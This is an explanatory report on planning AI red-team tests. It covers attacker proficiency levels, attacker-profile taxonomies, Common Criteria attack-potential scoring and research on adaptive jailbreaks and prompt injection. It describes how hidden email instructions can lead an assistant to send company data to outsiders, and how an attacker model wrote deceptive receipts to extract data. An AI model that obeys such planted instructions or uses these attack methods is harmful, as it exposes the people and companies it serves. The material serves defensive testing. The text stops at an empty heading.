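# Attacker Proficiency Levels in AI Red Teaming: How a Test Plan Sets the Adversary It Assumes

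## The four attacker levels and what a test plan uses them for

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would. The testers try to make the system produce harmful output, leak data or act against its own user, and the people responsible for the system then fix the weaknesses. Red teaming is much older than AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces its key concepts back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious settings. The phrase "AI red teaming" can also refer, as in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), to attacks people carry out with the help of AI, such as phishing messages that a model writes in the victim's language. Both meanings apply when one AI system attacks another.

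A red-team test gives evidence about the attackers it imitated, and much weaker evidence about any others. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) cautions that testers have limited time and resources, so real attackers may succeed even where every test attack failed. Whoever writes a test plan therefore has to decide which attacker the test imitates. They can record the decision briefly as an attacker level, the most advanced source of attack methods the plan assumes. The four levels are published attacks, open-source tools, proprietary techniques and AI-generated attacks.

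### One assistant, two tests

A threat model describes a system, its weaknesses and the circumstances in which someone might exploit them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a company's AI assistant that reads, writes and sends email for staff and can access private company data. Attackers with some knowledge of the assistant plant hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends company data to the attackers.

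Suppose the company tests this assistant twice. First, an employee spends an afternoon pasting 100 known jailbreaks from public websites into the chat window. Two of them work, and the employee reports a success rate of 2%. Later, the company hires a team of specialists for six weeks. The specialists choose 20 things an attacker might want, such as the customer list, write emails designed to obtain them, and rewrite each email when the assistant ignores it. They obtain nine of the 20 and report a success rate of 45%.

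Both tests used the same assistant and neither figure is wrong, but a manager who saw only the two percentages could conclude that security had collapsed between the tests. One figure counts prompts and the other counts goals. The employee had an afternoon and never revised anything, while the specialists had six weeks and revised constantly. The employee never sent the assistant an email, so the first report contains no evidence on the attack in CSET's example. Readers can see these differences only if each report states who the attacker was.

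The same difficulty arises with real models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested closed frontier models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns. Combining the two kinds of test ranked the models differently than either kind did alone. According to *JailbreakBench*, an open benchmark for jailbreak attacks, existing papers compute costs and success rates in incomparable ways, and many withhold the attack prompts or the code, so no one can repeat the test.

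Some recent results do state the attacker's resources. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works on most harmful requests in a domain) below an estimated $14,000. A company worried about an attacker with $2,000 can use that figure directly, but it leaves open whether an attacker with $200,000 would succeed.

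### The basic terms

The target is the model or complete system under test, with the safeguards it has in deployment. A safeguard is anything meant to stop misuse, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, or account checks. For the email assistant, the target should be the whole assistant with its mailbox access, even if the company rents the underlying model from a supplier. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testing the system as a whole because a secure, well-tested external model does not guarantee that the product around it is secure.

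A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in content an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the system from its user's task. Some sources define prompt injection more broadly. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) follows the forthcoming revision of ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, and treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection. The Japanese guide also divides prompt injection into "direct", which the user types, and "indirect", which arrives through documents or websites. Keeping jailbreaking and prompt injection separate helps in planning because they involve different attackers. The person who jailbreaks the email assistant is its user, while the person who injects instructions into it may be a stranger who has never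 had an account.

A static attack is fixed in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the attack based on the target's responses or knowledge of its defences. The employee with the 100 jailbreaks ran static attacks, and the specialists ran adaptive ones. The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* describes red teaming as "adversarial and dynamic", in contrast to benchmarking, which scores a system against a criterion set beforehand. By that description, the employee's test was closer to benchmarking than to red teaming.

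An attacker with black-box access sees only the target's inputs and outputs. An attacker with white-box access also sees its internals, such as the model's weights or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The Japan AI Safety Institute regards black-box testing as closest to the attacker's position and white-box testing as the way to check more of the countermeasures. It notes that buyers of a commercial model can usually run only black-box tests on the model itself. Black-box access is enough to do a great deal of harm. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, observes that single-turn jailbreaks require only the public prompt interface.

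The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attacker goals, that succeed within a stated budget of tries, hours or dollars. The definition includes a budget because language models do not always give the same answer to the same input. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try will probably fail in a single test, but an attacker who makes a hundred independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

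A test also needs a judge, the person or model that decides what counts as a success. The judge's mistakes directly affect the ASR. The AI judge in version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark had a false-safe rate of 17.1% (harmful answers that it marked as acceptable) and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% (the reverse error), and MLCommons does not consider those rates good enough for high-stakes decisions. CSET found AI judges in over half of the evaluation tools it surveyed. None of the tools explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI scores were.

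### The four levels

| Level | What the attacker has | What it costs to acquire | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published attacks | Attack texts and methods from papers, blogs and forums | Reading time and access to the target | Almost anyone |
| Open-source tools | Free software that sends attacks in bulk and often scores the answers | Some technical skill, setup time and query charges | Anyone able to install and run the software |
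| Proprietary techniques | Methods that a person or group devised and keeps private | Expert working time, or the price of hiring it | AI developers' red teams, security firms, well-funded criminal or state groups, some lone experts |
| Attacks generated by AI | A model that writes attacks and can revise them after each response | From query charges for an ordinary model up to the cost of training a special attacker | A basic version: anyone with modest technical skill. A specially trained attacker: few organisations |

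The step from published attacks to open-source tools is smaller than it looks, because many tools replay attacks that are already public. They let an attacker run those attacks in greater numbers and repeat them consistently. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. The tools differ in how much skill they require. Garak, from NVIDIA, comes with a ready set of prompts and is convenient to run. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework to which testers add their own data and code, so it is much less useful to someone who cannot program.

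An attacker with proprietary techniques can use methods that the defenders have probably not seen. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that providers of the latest commercial models have often already taken measures against known weaknesses. Testing such models with published attacks therefore mostly checks whether those measures work. To find other weaknesses, a company needs people who can devise new attacks, and the results will depend heavily on which people it hires.

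The fourth level covers a wide range. At the top end is the attacker model in *GPT-Red* (2026), which learned through self-play, in repeated training contests between attacker and defender. Early in training it produced crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it produced text that resembled the defending model's reasoning and, in one scenario, a convincing shop receipt that contained a false web address for extracting data. In one internal test the attacker worked across ten tasks, chose which one to attack and carried lessons from one attempt to the next.

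The least expensive fourth-level attacks can be hard to distinguish from second-level attacks, which use open-source tools. PyRIT, a freely available toolkit, can use an ordinary AI model to attack the target. The software belongs to the second level, but the levels classify attacks by where the method comes from, and here the model composes the attacks. A plan that uses this set-up should therefore count it as fourth level and name the attacking model, since a weak model and a specially trained one could produce very different results with the same software.

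Before a test, the attacker level determines what the company has to obtain: a collection of known attacks, an engineer who can run the tools, outside specialists, or an attacking model and the money to run it. After the test, the level limits what anyone can claim from the result. If all 100 jailbreaks had failed, the employee's afternoon of testing could have supported the claim that the assistant resisted those published attacks in that chat window, but neither test could support the claim that the assistant is secure.

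### Why the order is not a ranking of danger

The levels sort methods by source and indicate little about the person using them. An expert intruder may well choose a public jailbreak because it is free and reveals no secrets. A novice may run an AI attacker without understanding the attacks it writes. The novice's advantage has limits. The Japan AI Safety Institute found that AI agents need a fair amount of tuning and a knowledgeable operator, and CSET judged generative AI not creative enough for red teaming. *GPT-Red* is good evidence that the best attacker models are now creative enough, but it does not show that a novice could obtain one.

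Simple attacks also account for much of the real risk. According to *Attack Atlas* (2024), attacks in practice are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, and a poorly protected system may reveal its system prompt to anyone who asks for it directly. When Goel and colleagues applied publicly known attacks to 39 text models, 35 received a lower safety grade than they had without the attacks. A company that skips to the fourth level because it sounds the most serious could miss the attacks it is most likely to face.

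A system that withstands attackers at one level may still fail against those at an earlier level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using human experts in addition to automated attacks because they find what automated tools miss, particularly attacks that take several steps or depend on context. The Japanese guide adds that AI agents sometimes find routes that experts had not considered. A real attacker with proprietary techniques can also read the public literature and download the tools, so a plan set at the third level should include the first two.

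The attacks that belong to each level also change over time. A private technique becomes a published attack when someone describes it in a blog post, and it moves into the tools once a maintainer adds it. That second step can take a long time or never happen. CSET points out that tools with a fixed set of prompts need an active developer to keep up with new attacks, and many of the tools it examined lack one. A plan that names a level should therefore give a date and, for tools, the version number.

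### Where the four-way division comes from

Neither of the two most obvious documents to check provides an official source. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), numbered TS 42119-7, is a planned technical specification on red teaming for all types of AI system. ISO/IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025. Its scope covers terminology, the identification of risks, objectives and attack vectors, methods for planning and running a test, reporting, and the place of red teaming in a system's life cycle. The scope statement does not mention attacker skill or attacker levels, but it is short, so the finished specification could still include them.

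The proposal for Part 8, which builds on Part 7, describes assessment methods as fragmented and aims to make results comparable. It leaves quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts, to the testers.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, first published in September 2024 and revised in March 2025, comes closer. It divides attacks into those carried out by automated tools, by experts working manually and by AI agents. But these categories describe how the testers work, and the automated tools run through a database of prepared attacks, which would put published attacks and many open-source tools in the same category. The planning chapter covers the assumed attackers, but mainly their position, which may be outside on the internet, inside the office, or in the data centre with an administrator's privileges. The planning checklist in the annex ranges from network diagrams and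 plug-ins to existing defences and the results of earlier red teaming, but has no entry for the attacker's skill or money.

MLCommons divides users into only two types, naive and knowledgeable, for the prompts in its safety benchmark. The four levels are best treated as a working division with no known author and no official standing. A company that writes "level three" into a contract should define the term, because the contractor can't look it up in a standard.

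A test plan has to specify more than the attacker level, even when that level is well defined. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes questions for test designers, including which threat model the test probes, which vulnerability it aims to find, what counts as success and which methods the team may use. The attacker level addresses the question about methods. For the email assistant, a usable entry would describe outsiders with black-box access who send adaptive prompt injections by email, using proprietary techniques and everything public, with three specialists for six weeks and a human judge. Most of that entry covers the attacker's people, time and access, which belong in the attacker profile.

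## Describing the attacker the plan assumes

An attacker profile describes the assumed adversary by skill, knowledge, people, money, time and access. The profile should determine the attacker level. A company that picks the level first, perhaps because a vendor has offered it AI-generated attacks, ends up testing against whichever attacker the vendor can imitate. A safer order is to name the harm, list who would want to cause it, describe each of those actors, and then use those descriptions to set the attacker level and the access the testers should have.

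### From the harm to a list of actors

The plan must define the harm narrowly enough to suggest how an attacker would cause it. For the email assistant, "a data breach" could happen in many ways, while "someone outside the company obtains the customer list" suggests an attack through the mailbox. CSET compares this choice with a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars. If it fears a visitor who could persuade an employee to open the vault, it provides personnel files instead, since lockpicks would make the visitor look suspicious.

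Some harms occur without an attacker. CSET also describes a general chatbot that gives false legal advice to people with no legal background, who act on it and may face fines. Nobody in that scenario wants the harm, so the testers should behave like ordinary users and the plan needs no attacker profile.

Motive determines which attackers the plan considers. The people who might want a customer list include a competitor, a criminal who would sell it, a salesperson about to leave, and a curious stranger who has just read about prompt injection. Common Criteria (2022), a scheme under which independent laboratories test the security of IT products, says motive can indicate how likely an attack is, how much the asset is worth, and how much expertise and money the attacker would commit. It warns that motive indicates little about likelihood except at the extremes. The attacker's commitment matters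 most for a profile, because a highly motivated attacker will probably acquire whatever skills are missing. The profile of a competitor with no AI staff should therefore assume that the competitor will hire some.

Two of these actors are enough to show the remaining steps: the curious stranger and a team of three specialists that a competitor hires for six weeks.

### Six attributes and their tiers

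It is easy to describe an attacker badly, because words like "sophisticated" and "well-resourced" mean different things to different readers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) splits the description into six attributes with a total of 29 tiers. Zhang wrote the taxonomy mainly for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons in mind. The attributes also apply to other systems with some adjustment.

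| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Basic: writes prompts in existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs and controls own copy of a model | Advanced: builds workflows and infrastructure around models | Expert: changes model weights directly | Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed: knows nothing relevant | Aware: knows concepts, can follow protocols | Educated: some expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: executes and troubleshoots alone | Authoritative: intuitive mastery, innovates |
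| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one to four people who share all the work | Group: about 4–12 people, informal leader | Specialised: 12–30 people, defined roles | Structured: 30–100 people, central command | Institutional: 100 or more, knowledge outlasts its members |
| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional access | Dedicated: own purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large facilities sustained over time | (no fifth tier) |
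| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Domain knowledge is what the actor knows about the field relevant to the harm without help from AI. For a biological weapon, that field would be microbiology, and for the email assistant, the nearest equivalent is email fraud and network security. Infrastructure covers what the actor can already use, and financial capacity covers what they could still buy.

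The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. Zhang derived four of the attributes from existing theories, such as a typology of terrorist organisations that its author had applied to 254 cases. Only the money and time tiers are based on data about what attackers spent and how long they took, and the money data come largely from physical attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Zhang calls the top money tier preliminary. The boundaries are useful as a common vocabulary, but nobody has shown that crossing one makes an attack on an AI system more likely to succeed.

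The curious stranger is in tier 1 on every row. The hired team's tier varies by row. At an assumed $5,000 per person per week, three people for six weeks cost $90,000, which is tier 3 for money. Six weeks is tier 4 for time, and the team's domain knowledge is also tier 4. Its technical sophistication is tier 3 or 4, depending on whether anyone on the team can retrain a model. Its organisation is tier 1, because three people share all the work.

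Zhang considers this unevenness the most informative part of a profile, and compares two attackers. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone for several months with a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million and a planning horizon of under a week. Both could be called "moderately capable", but they call for different evaluations. Because the researcher already has the knowledge, an evaluation should recruit participants with real expertise and test whether the model helps with planning. The criminals know little about their targets, so the evaluation should test whether the model provides that knowledge.

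The same examples show how loosely people can apply the tiers. Zhang rates the researcher at tier 2 for technical sophistication but describes minimal experience beyond consumer chat interfaces, which fits tier 1. Zhang also describes the criminal group's fluency as "intermediate" but rates it "advanced". Two companies can make similar errors, so a plan should state the fact behind each tier ("can fine-tune an open-weight model") as well as the number.

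For the email assistant, the planner should also add two rows that the matrix lacks, one for what the attacker knows about this particular target and one for how the attacker can reach it. These rows matter little for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect, but they matter a great deal for a private company's assistant, because an outsider can send it mail and an employee can also read its instructions.

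### Reading off the level and the access

An actor's tiers for technical sophistication, money and time mostly determine which of the four attacker levels fits, though Zhang doesn't connect the tiers to the levels. An actor in the lowest tier of all three will use published attacks. Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can also install open-source tools. Proprietary techniques require either an expert or the money to hire one, and usually weeks of work. An actor who can build workflows around models can have a model write the attacks, though training a special attacker model takes expert skill and much more money. Zhang places a set of processors for fine-tuning an open-weight model in the $50,000–$1 million tier, and large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the tier above.

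Testers therefore use published attacks to simulate the stranger and proprietary techniques to simulate the hired team. A plan that covers both actors uses the higher proficiency level. The level normally matches the strongest plausible attacker, the most capable adversary with both a reason and a realistic opportunity to attack.

Access depends on the actor's position. The stranger and the hired team see only what the assistant sends back, so their testers should have black-box access. The departing salesperson may be able to read the system prompt, so testers who imitate that person should receive it too. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, even the stranger can download and study the weights, so testers should have white-box access to the model, though not to the rest of the company's system.

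The other attributes shape how the test runs, and Zhang attaches a design question to each. If the assumed attacker already knows the field, testers can supply the steps that attacker could do unaided, so that the test does not fail where the real attacker would succeed. If the attacker has an organisation, one tester in one session will probably understate the threat, so several people with different roles should work over several sessions. The test environment should match the assumed infrastructure. Time needs particular care because testers spend their first hours learning an unfamiliar system, and a test that stops soon afterwards may measure their learning more than their ability to attack.

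A small budget can distort a result in the same way. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they had larger token budgets, meaning they could process and generate more text. Earlier evaluations with small budgets had therefore underestimated what an attacker with such a model could do.

### How twelve developers describe their attackers

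Few AI developers publish nearly this much detail. Zhang collected every description of a CBRN or cyber attacker in the frontier safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. In these policies, developers set out how they will evaluate and limit severe risks from their models.

Magic gives the most concrete description. Its 2024 policy considers a malicious actor with three months, $1 million of computing power and the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, which is enough detail to build a test around. Amazon specifies an individual with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, but gives no time or budget. OpenAI defines its "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind refers to "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks without stating their resources. Anthropic describes several actors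 for CBRN weapons, from people with undergraduate science degrees to moderately resourced teams with expert support, but none for cyberattacks. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor in either domain.

The survey covers only these policies, so a developer with an empty entry may well describe attackers elsewhere, such as in a model's documentation. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published such descriptions. The problem is hardest for them because they can't withdraw a model after someone has downloaded it.

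Vague descriptions make it impossible to check whether a test was realistic. In their policies, Meta aims to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", and OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what attackers would extract from the model. Zhang asks whether, given such aims, a test should count an attack as successful if it works once in five attempts, or once in 100. Magic's student, with three months and $1 million, could clearly make 100 attempts. Microsoft's policy refers to a "low-skilled actor" but leaves out the facts needed to answer the question.

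These descriptions mostly concern people a model might help, and a plan may need to describe a different person for each harm. Google DeepMind reasons in its policy that the actors who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing the model. A test of the model's refusals and a test of the security around its weights would then assume different attackers.

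### The older scales: RAND and STIX

Google DeepMind's argument relies on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to help AI companies decide how well to guard a model against theft. It has five operational capacity levels:

- OC1: amateur attempts
- OC2: professional opportunistic efforts
- OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats
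- OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
- OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions

Each level combines people, skill, infrastructure, money and time. In an OC2 operation, one person proficient in information security has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. An OC5 operation can be comparable to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on it and can draw on a state's resources.

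A single label is convenient in a contract, and the scale has come into wider use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses the same five levels to match protective measures to attackers who want a company's research ideas instead of its weights. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming, calibrated to the adversary, as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security.

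The scale is convenient, but each level fixes all the attributes together. The competitor's hired team has three people, six weeks and $90,000. That is too much money for OC2, but the OC3 label suggests a crime syndicate or an insider. The scale also measures what an attacker needs to break into a company and copy a very large file. Someone who wants to jailbreak a public chatbot needs no cyber infrastructure and no way into the building, so an OC2 attacker may be far more dangerous to a model's refusals than to its weights.

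STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for exchanging information about cyber threats. It grades an actor's sophistication on a seven-level scale: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. These range from people who use existing tools without understanding them to people who discover and exploit unknown weaknesses. Zhang modelled the technical sophistication tiers on this scale. STIX records an actor's type and role in separate fields, with values such as "criminal" and "malware-author", and Zhang notes that all these fields serve mainly as labels for sharing intelligence. They don't cover an actor's budget or time. A company that already receives threat intelligence in this format can use it to see which actors analysts have found in its industry, then fill in the rest of the profile itself.

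### Scoring attack potential with Common Criteria

The evaluation methodology of Common Criteria turns a description into a number called attack potential. An evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds the points. A higher total means the attack requires more of the attacker. To compare two attackers, the evaluator scores the attack each would carry out.

The point values below come from the 2022 edition. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fourth ISO edition of the methodology, replaced it in May 2026. Its list of main changes includes terminology and the evaluators' work steps but no new point values. Anyone scoring a product for certification should still use the 2026 table.

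| Factor | Points | Curious stranger | Hired team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 | One afternoon: 0 | Six weeks: 7 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
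| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none = attack impossible | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | | 0 | 18 |

A stranger copies a prompt injection from a blog and emails it to an AI assistant. A hired team builds its own imitation of the assistant, spends six weeks developing emails and scripts against it, and needs access to the real one for less than a day. A team of three specialists in the same field counts as "expert" under Common Criteria, which reserves "multiple experts" for attacks that require expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

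Totals of 0–9 are Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High, so the stranger's attack is Basic and the team's is Moderate. If the company claims that its assistant resists attackers of Moderate potential, the claim is false if either attack works. The claim is still true if only a 22-point attack works, but the company then has a known weakness that it has chosen to accept. Under Common Criteria, the company sets the level it claims by scoring every attack that must not succeed and taking the highest total.

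Small changes to the scenario can change the score considerably. If the team obtained the assistant's system prompt from a supplier bound by a confidentiality agreement, the prompt would count as restricted knowledge and the total would rise to 21, which is High. If the team could not build an imitation and had to practise on the real mailbox for six weeks at the risk of discovery, the window would be "difficult" and the total would be 27, which is Beyond High. If someone at the company were certain to notice within two weeks, the attack would be impossible. The window factor therefore reflects the protection the company gets from monitoring its mailbox, which none of Zhang's six attributes would.

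Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting to the technology. Its worked example is a login code of at least four digits with no repeats and no simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possibilities for the shortest codes. The terminal locks after six failures, so an attacker can try about 60 codes an hour and will succeed after 42 hours on average. This gives a score of 1, which the text describes as below Basic, although the table's Basic band starts at 0. Limiting the number of attempts makes guessing take longer, which raises the score, and this applies directly to AI systems.

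### Where the scoring fits AI badly

The table was written for products such as operating systems and smartcards, and it doesn't cover some features of AI systems. Common Criteria leaves unlikely chance events out of the basic model and lets the evaluator adjust the rating by hand, but attacks on language models often depend on chance. The table also has no row for the number of queries or their cost, so FAR.AI's dollar estimates of a jailbreak's cost could enter it only indirectly, as time or equipment.

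*ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal on the website of BSI, the UK's national standards body, concludes that evaluators cannot apply the table to deep learning without changes or more guidance. It suggests defining the factors in terms that AI researchers already use, such as black-box or white-box access, hours of processor time and the minimum number of queries. For a low-risk product, evaluators would concentrate on black-box attacks by people who know little about deep learning. For a self-driving car, they would assume an attacker who knows the training data, the model's design and its defences.

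Part of the motive is to reduce evaluators' workload. They must search public sources for known attacks, and by the proposal's count, about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, against 57 with "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A suitable table would let evaluators discard papers on attacks beyond the assumed attacker's means. However, the planned standard focuses on image recognition, and ISO still lists it as under development. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the working group responsible, has also started a project to extend Common Criteria itself to AI functions. For language models, planners currently have to adapt the table themselves.

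The score also depends on what other people have published. If one of the hired specialists describes the successful email in a blog post, the next attacker needs an afternoon, no expertise and no special equipment, and an 18-point attack becomes a 0-point attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) measured this effect on a similar scale for vehicle electronics and found that the state of expert knowledge alone could move the points for time and expertise by up to 16, more than any bounded rating band spans. One attack, which disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse, received all four possible ratings as the assumptions changed. AI models change faster than vehicle hardware, so a score for an AI system probably goes out of date sooner and, like an attacker level, needs a date.

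Reuse makes the difficulty worse, because the general table adds the time to find a weakness to the time to exploit it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compares this table with the smartcard version, which scores identification and exploitation separately. Separate scores suit AI better because a universal jailbreak may take an expert weeks to find and a novice seconds to paste. GlobalPlatform describes the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic" and notes that evaluations do not really consider attacks in several parts. A planner who uses the table for an AI system should therefore score each attack twice, once for the person who invents it and once for the person who copies it.

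### Evidence on real attackers

Records of past attacks can be used to check an invented profile. *Attack Atlas* reported that many real attacks are simple, which supports including the curious stranger in almost any plan. For data on how long attacks last, Zhang draws on the 2026 report of Mandiant, a security company that investigates intrusions into computer networks. In 2025 the median intruder had been inside a network for 14 days when someone noticed. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% more than six months. Among the 272 terrorism cases in a US database that had usable dates, a quarter of the plots took 20 days or less from first preparation to the end, and a quarter took 286 days or more.

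Neither set of figures measures attacks on AI systems, and Zhang treats both as rough proxies. They also measure different phases. Investigators usually begin when the attacker got in, because earlier reconnaissance and tool-building leave few traces. A planner who gave the hired team 14 days based on Mandiant's median would leave out the team's weeks of preparation.

The larger problem is that these records include only attackers who were caught. The median leaves out intruders who are still hidden, so the figures under-represent patient and careful attackers. In the terrorism data, only 272 of the 1,360 cases also have usable dates, and the rest may have followed a different pattern.

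AI developers' reports on misuse have the same bias in a stronger form. A developer can monitor the accounts on its own service and close those that break its rules, and its reports on real attackers start from what that monitoring caught. Clumsy attackers are easier to catch than those whose requests look like ordinary work. As Zhang points out, developers cannot monitor an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so an attacker who wants to avoid attention can use one. A method's appearance in a developer's report is good reason to include it in a plan, but its absence is weak evidence that nobody uses it. Prompt injection is especially easy to miss, because when an outsider emails instructions to a company's assistant, the model developer's logs would show only a customer's assistant reading its mail.

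## Why the plan should reach the strongest plausible attacker

The company with the email assistant could test it against the curious stranger, find nothing, and stop. The case for also testing it against the hired team rests on three premises:

1. Attackers choose their methods after the defence is in place and can adjust them to it.
2. A single success can be enough to cause the harm.
3. Once someone has found a method that works, other people can copy it.

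If all three premises hold, a good result against weak attackers puts no upper limit on how often a strong one will succeed. Each premise is weaker for some systems than for others.

### How well the premises hold

When a company launches an assistant, it commits itself to a defence that attackers can then study, though how much they learn varies. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps an attacker to know about a defence called MELON. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the data it was reading. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so trial and error accounted for most of the success. An attacker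 who gets no feedback is worse off. If the email assistant never replies to strangers, the hired team cannot tell why a message failed and has to practise on an imitation of the assistant.

An attacker who wants the customer list needs to succeed only once, because the company cannot take the list back. Zhang describes the same imbalance in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs one working exploit and the defender has to guard every route. One success is less likely to be enough for harms that take many steps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) points out that harms to public safety often require a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot once and gets a useful paragraph about a pathogen is still a long way from a weapon. For that kind of harm, the plan should count jailbreaks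 that work reliably over many requests.

Evidence on copying comes from a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. In tests after the contest, some families of attack worked across several models and scenarios. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A collection of attacks that once beat a weak model may therefore be a poor test of a strong one.

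Reusing known attack strategies helps some attackers more than others. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had AI models attack Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without a list of strategies that had already worked on an older Gemini model. With a weaker attacking model, the list cut the share of scenarios in which the target resisted the attack from 91% to 73%. The list made almost no difference with a much stronger attacking model (35% without it, 34% with it), presumably because that model could find the strategies itself.

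Shared methods also go out of date, and many never become public. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attack tool that they could download and run, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on. Most developers of these tools withhold them because they fear misuse. A planner should therefore expect some successful methods to spread quickly and others to stay with the people who found them.

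### From ciphers to image classifiers

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security researchers have since made it standard to assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that a defence doesn't pass a test only because the attacker was ignorant.

Machine learning researchers relearned the lesson with adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Many defences looked good when their inventors tested them with existing attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images. The next year Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several newer defences had merely obscured the gradient, which standard attacks use to calculate how to change the image.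 Those attacks failed, but the classifiers were no more robust, and attacks that worked around the obscured gradient succeeded. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, whose inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks but had not attacked them hard enough.

Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, which argues that language model defences are tested less well than image classifiers were a decade earlier. Many developers reuse a fixed set of old jailbreaks, or run a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defence. Language models are also harder to test well. Algorithms that needed little computing power could find attacks on image classifiers far better than any person could, but skilled people were still better than algorithms at finding attacks on language models in 2025.

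### Twelve defences, tested again

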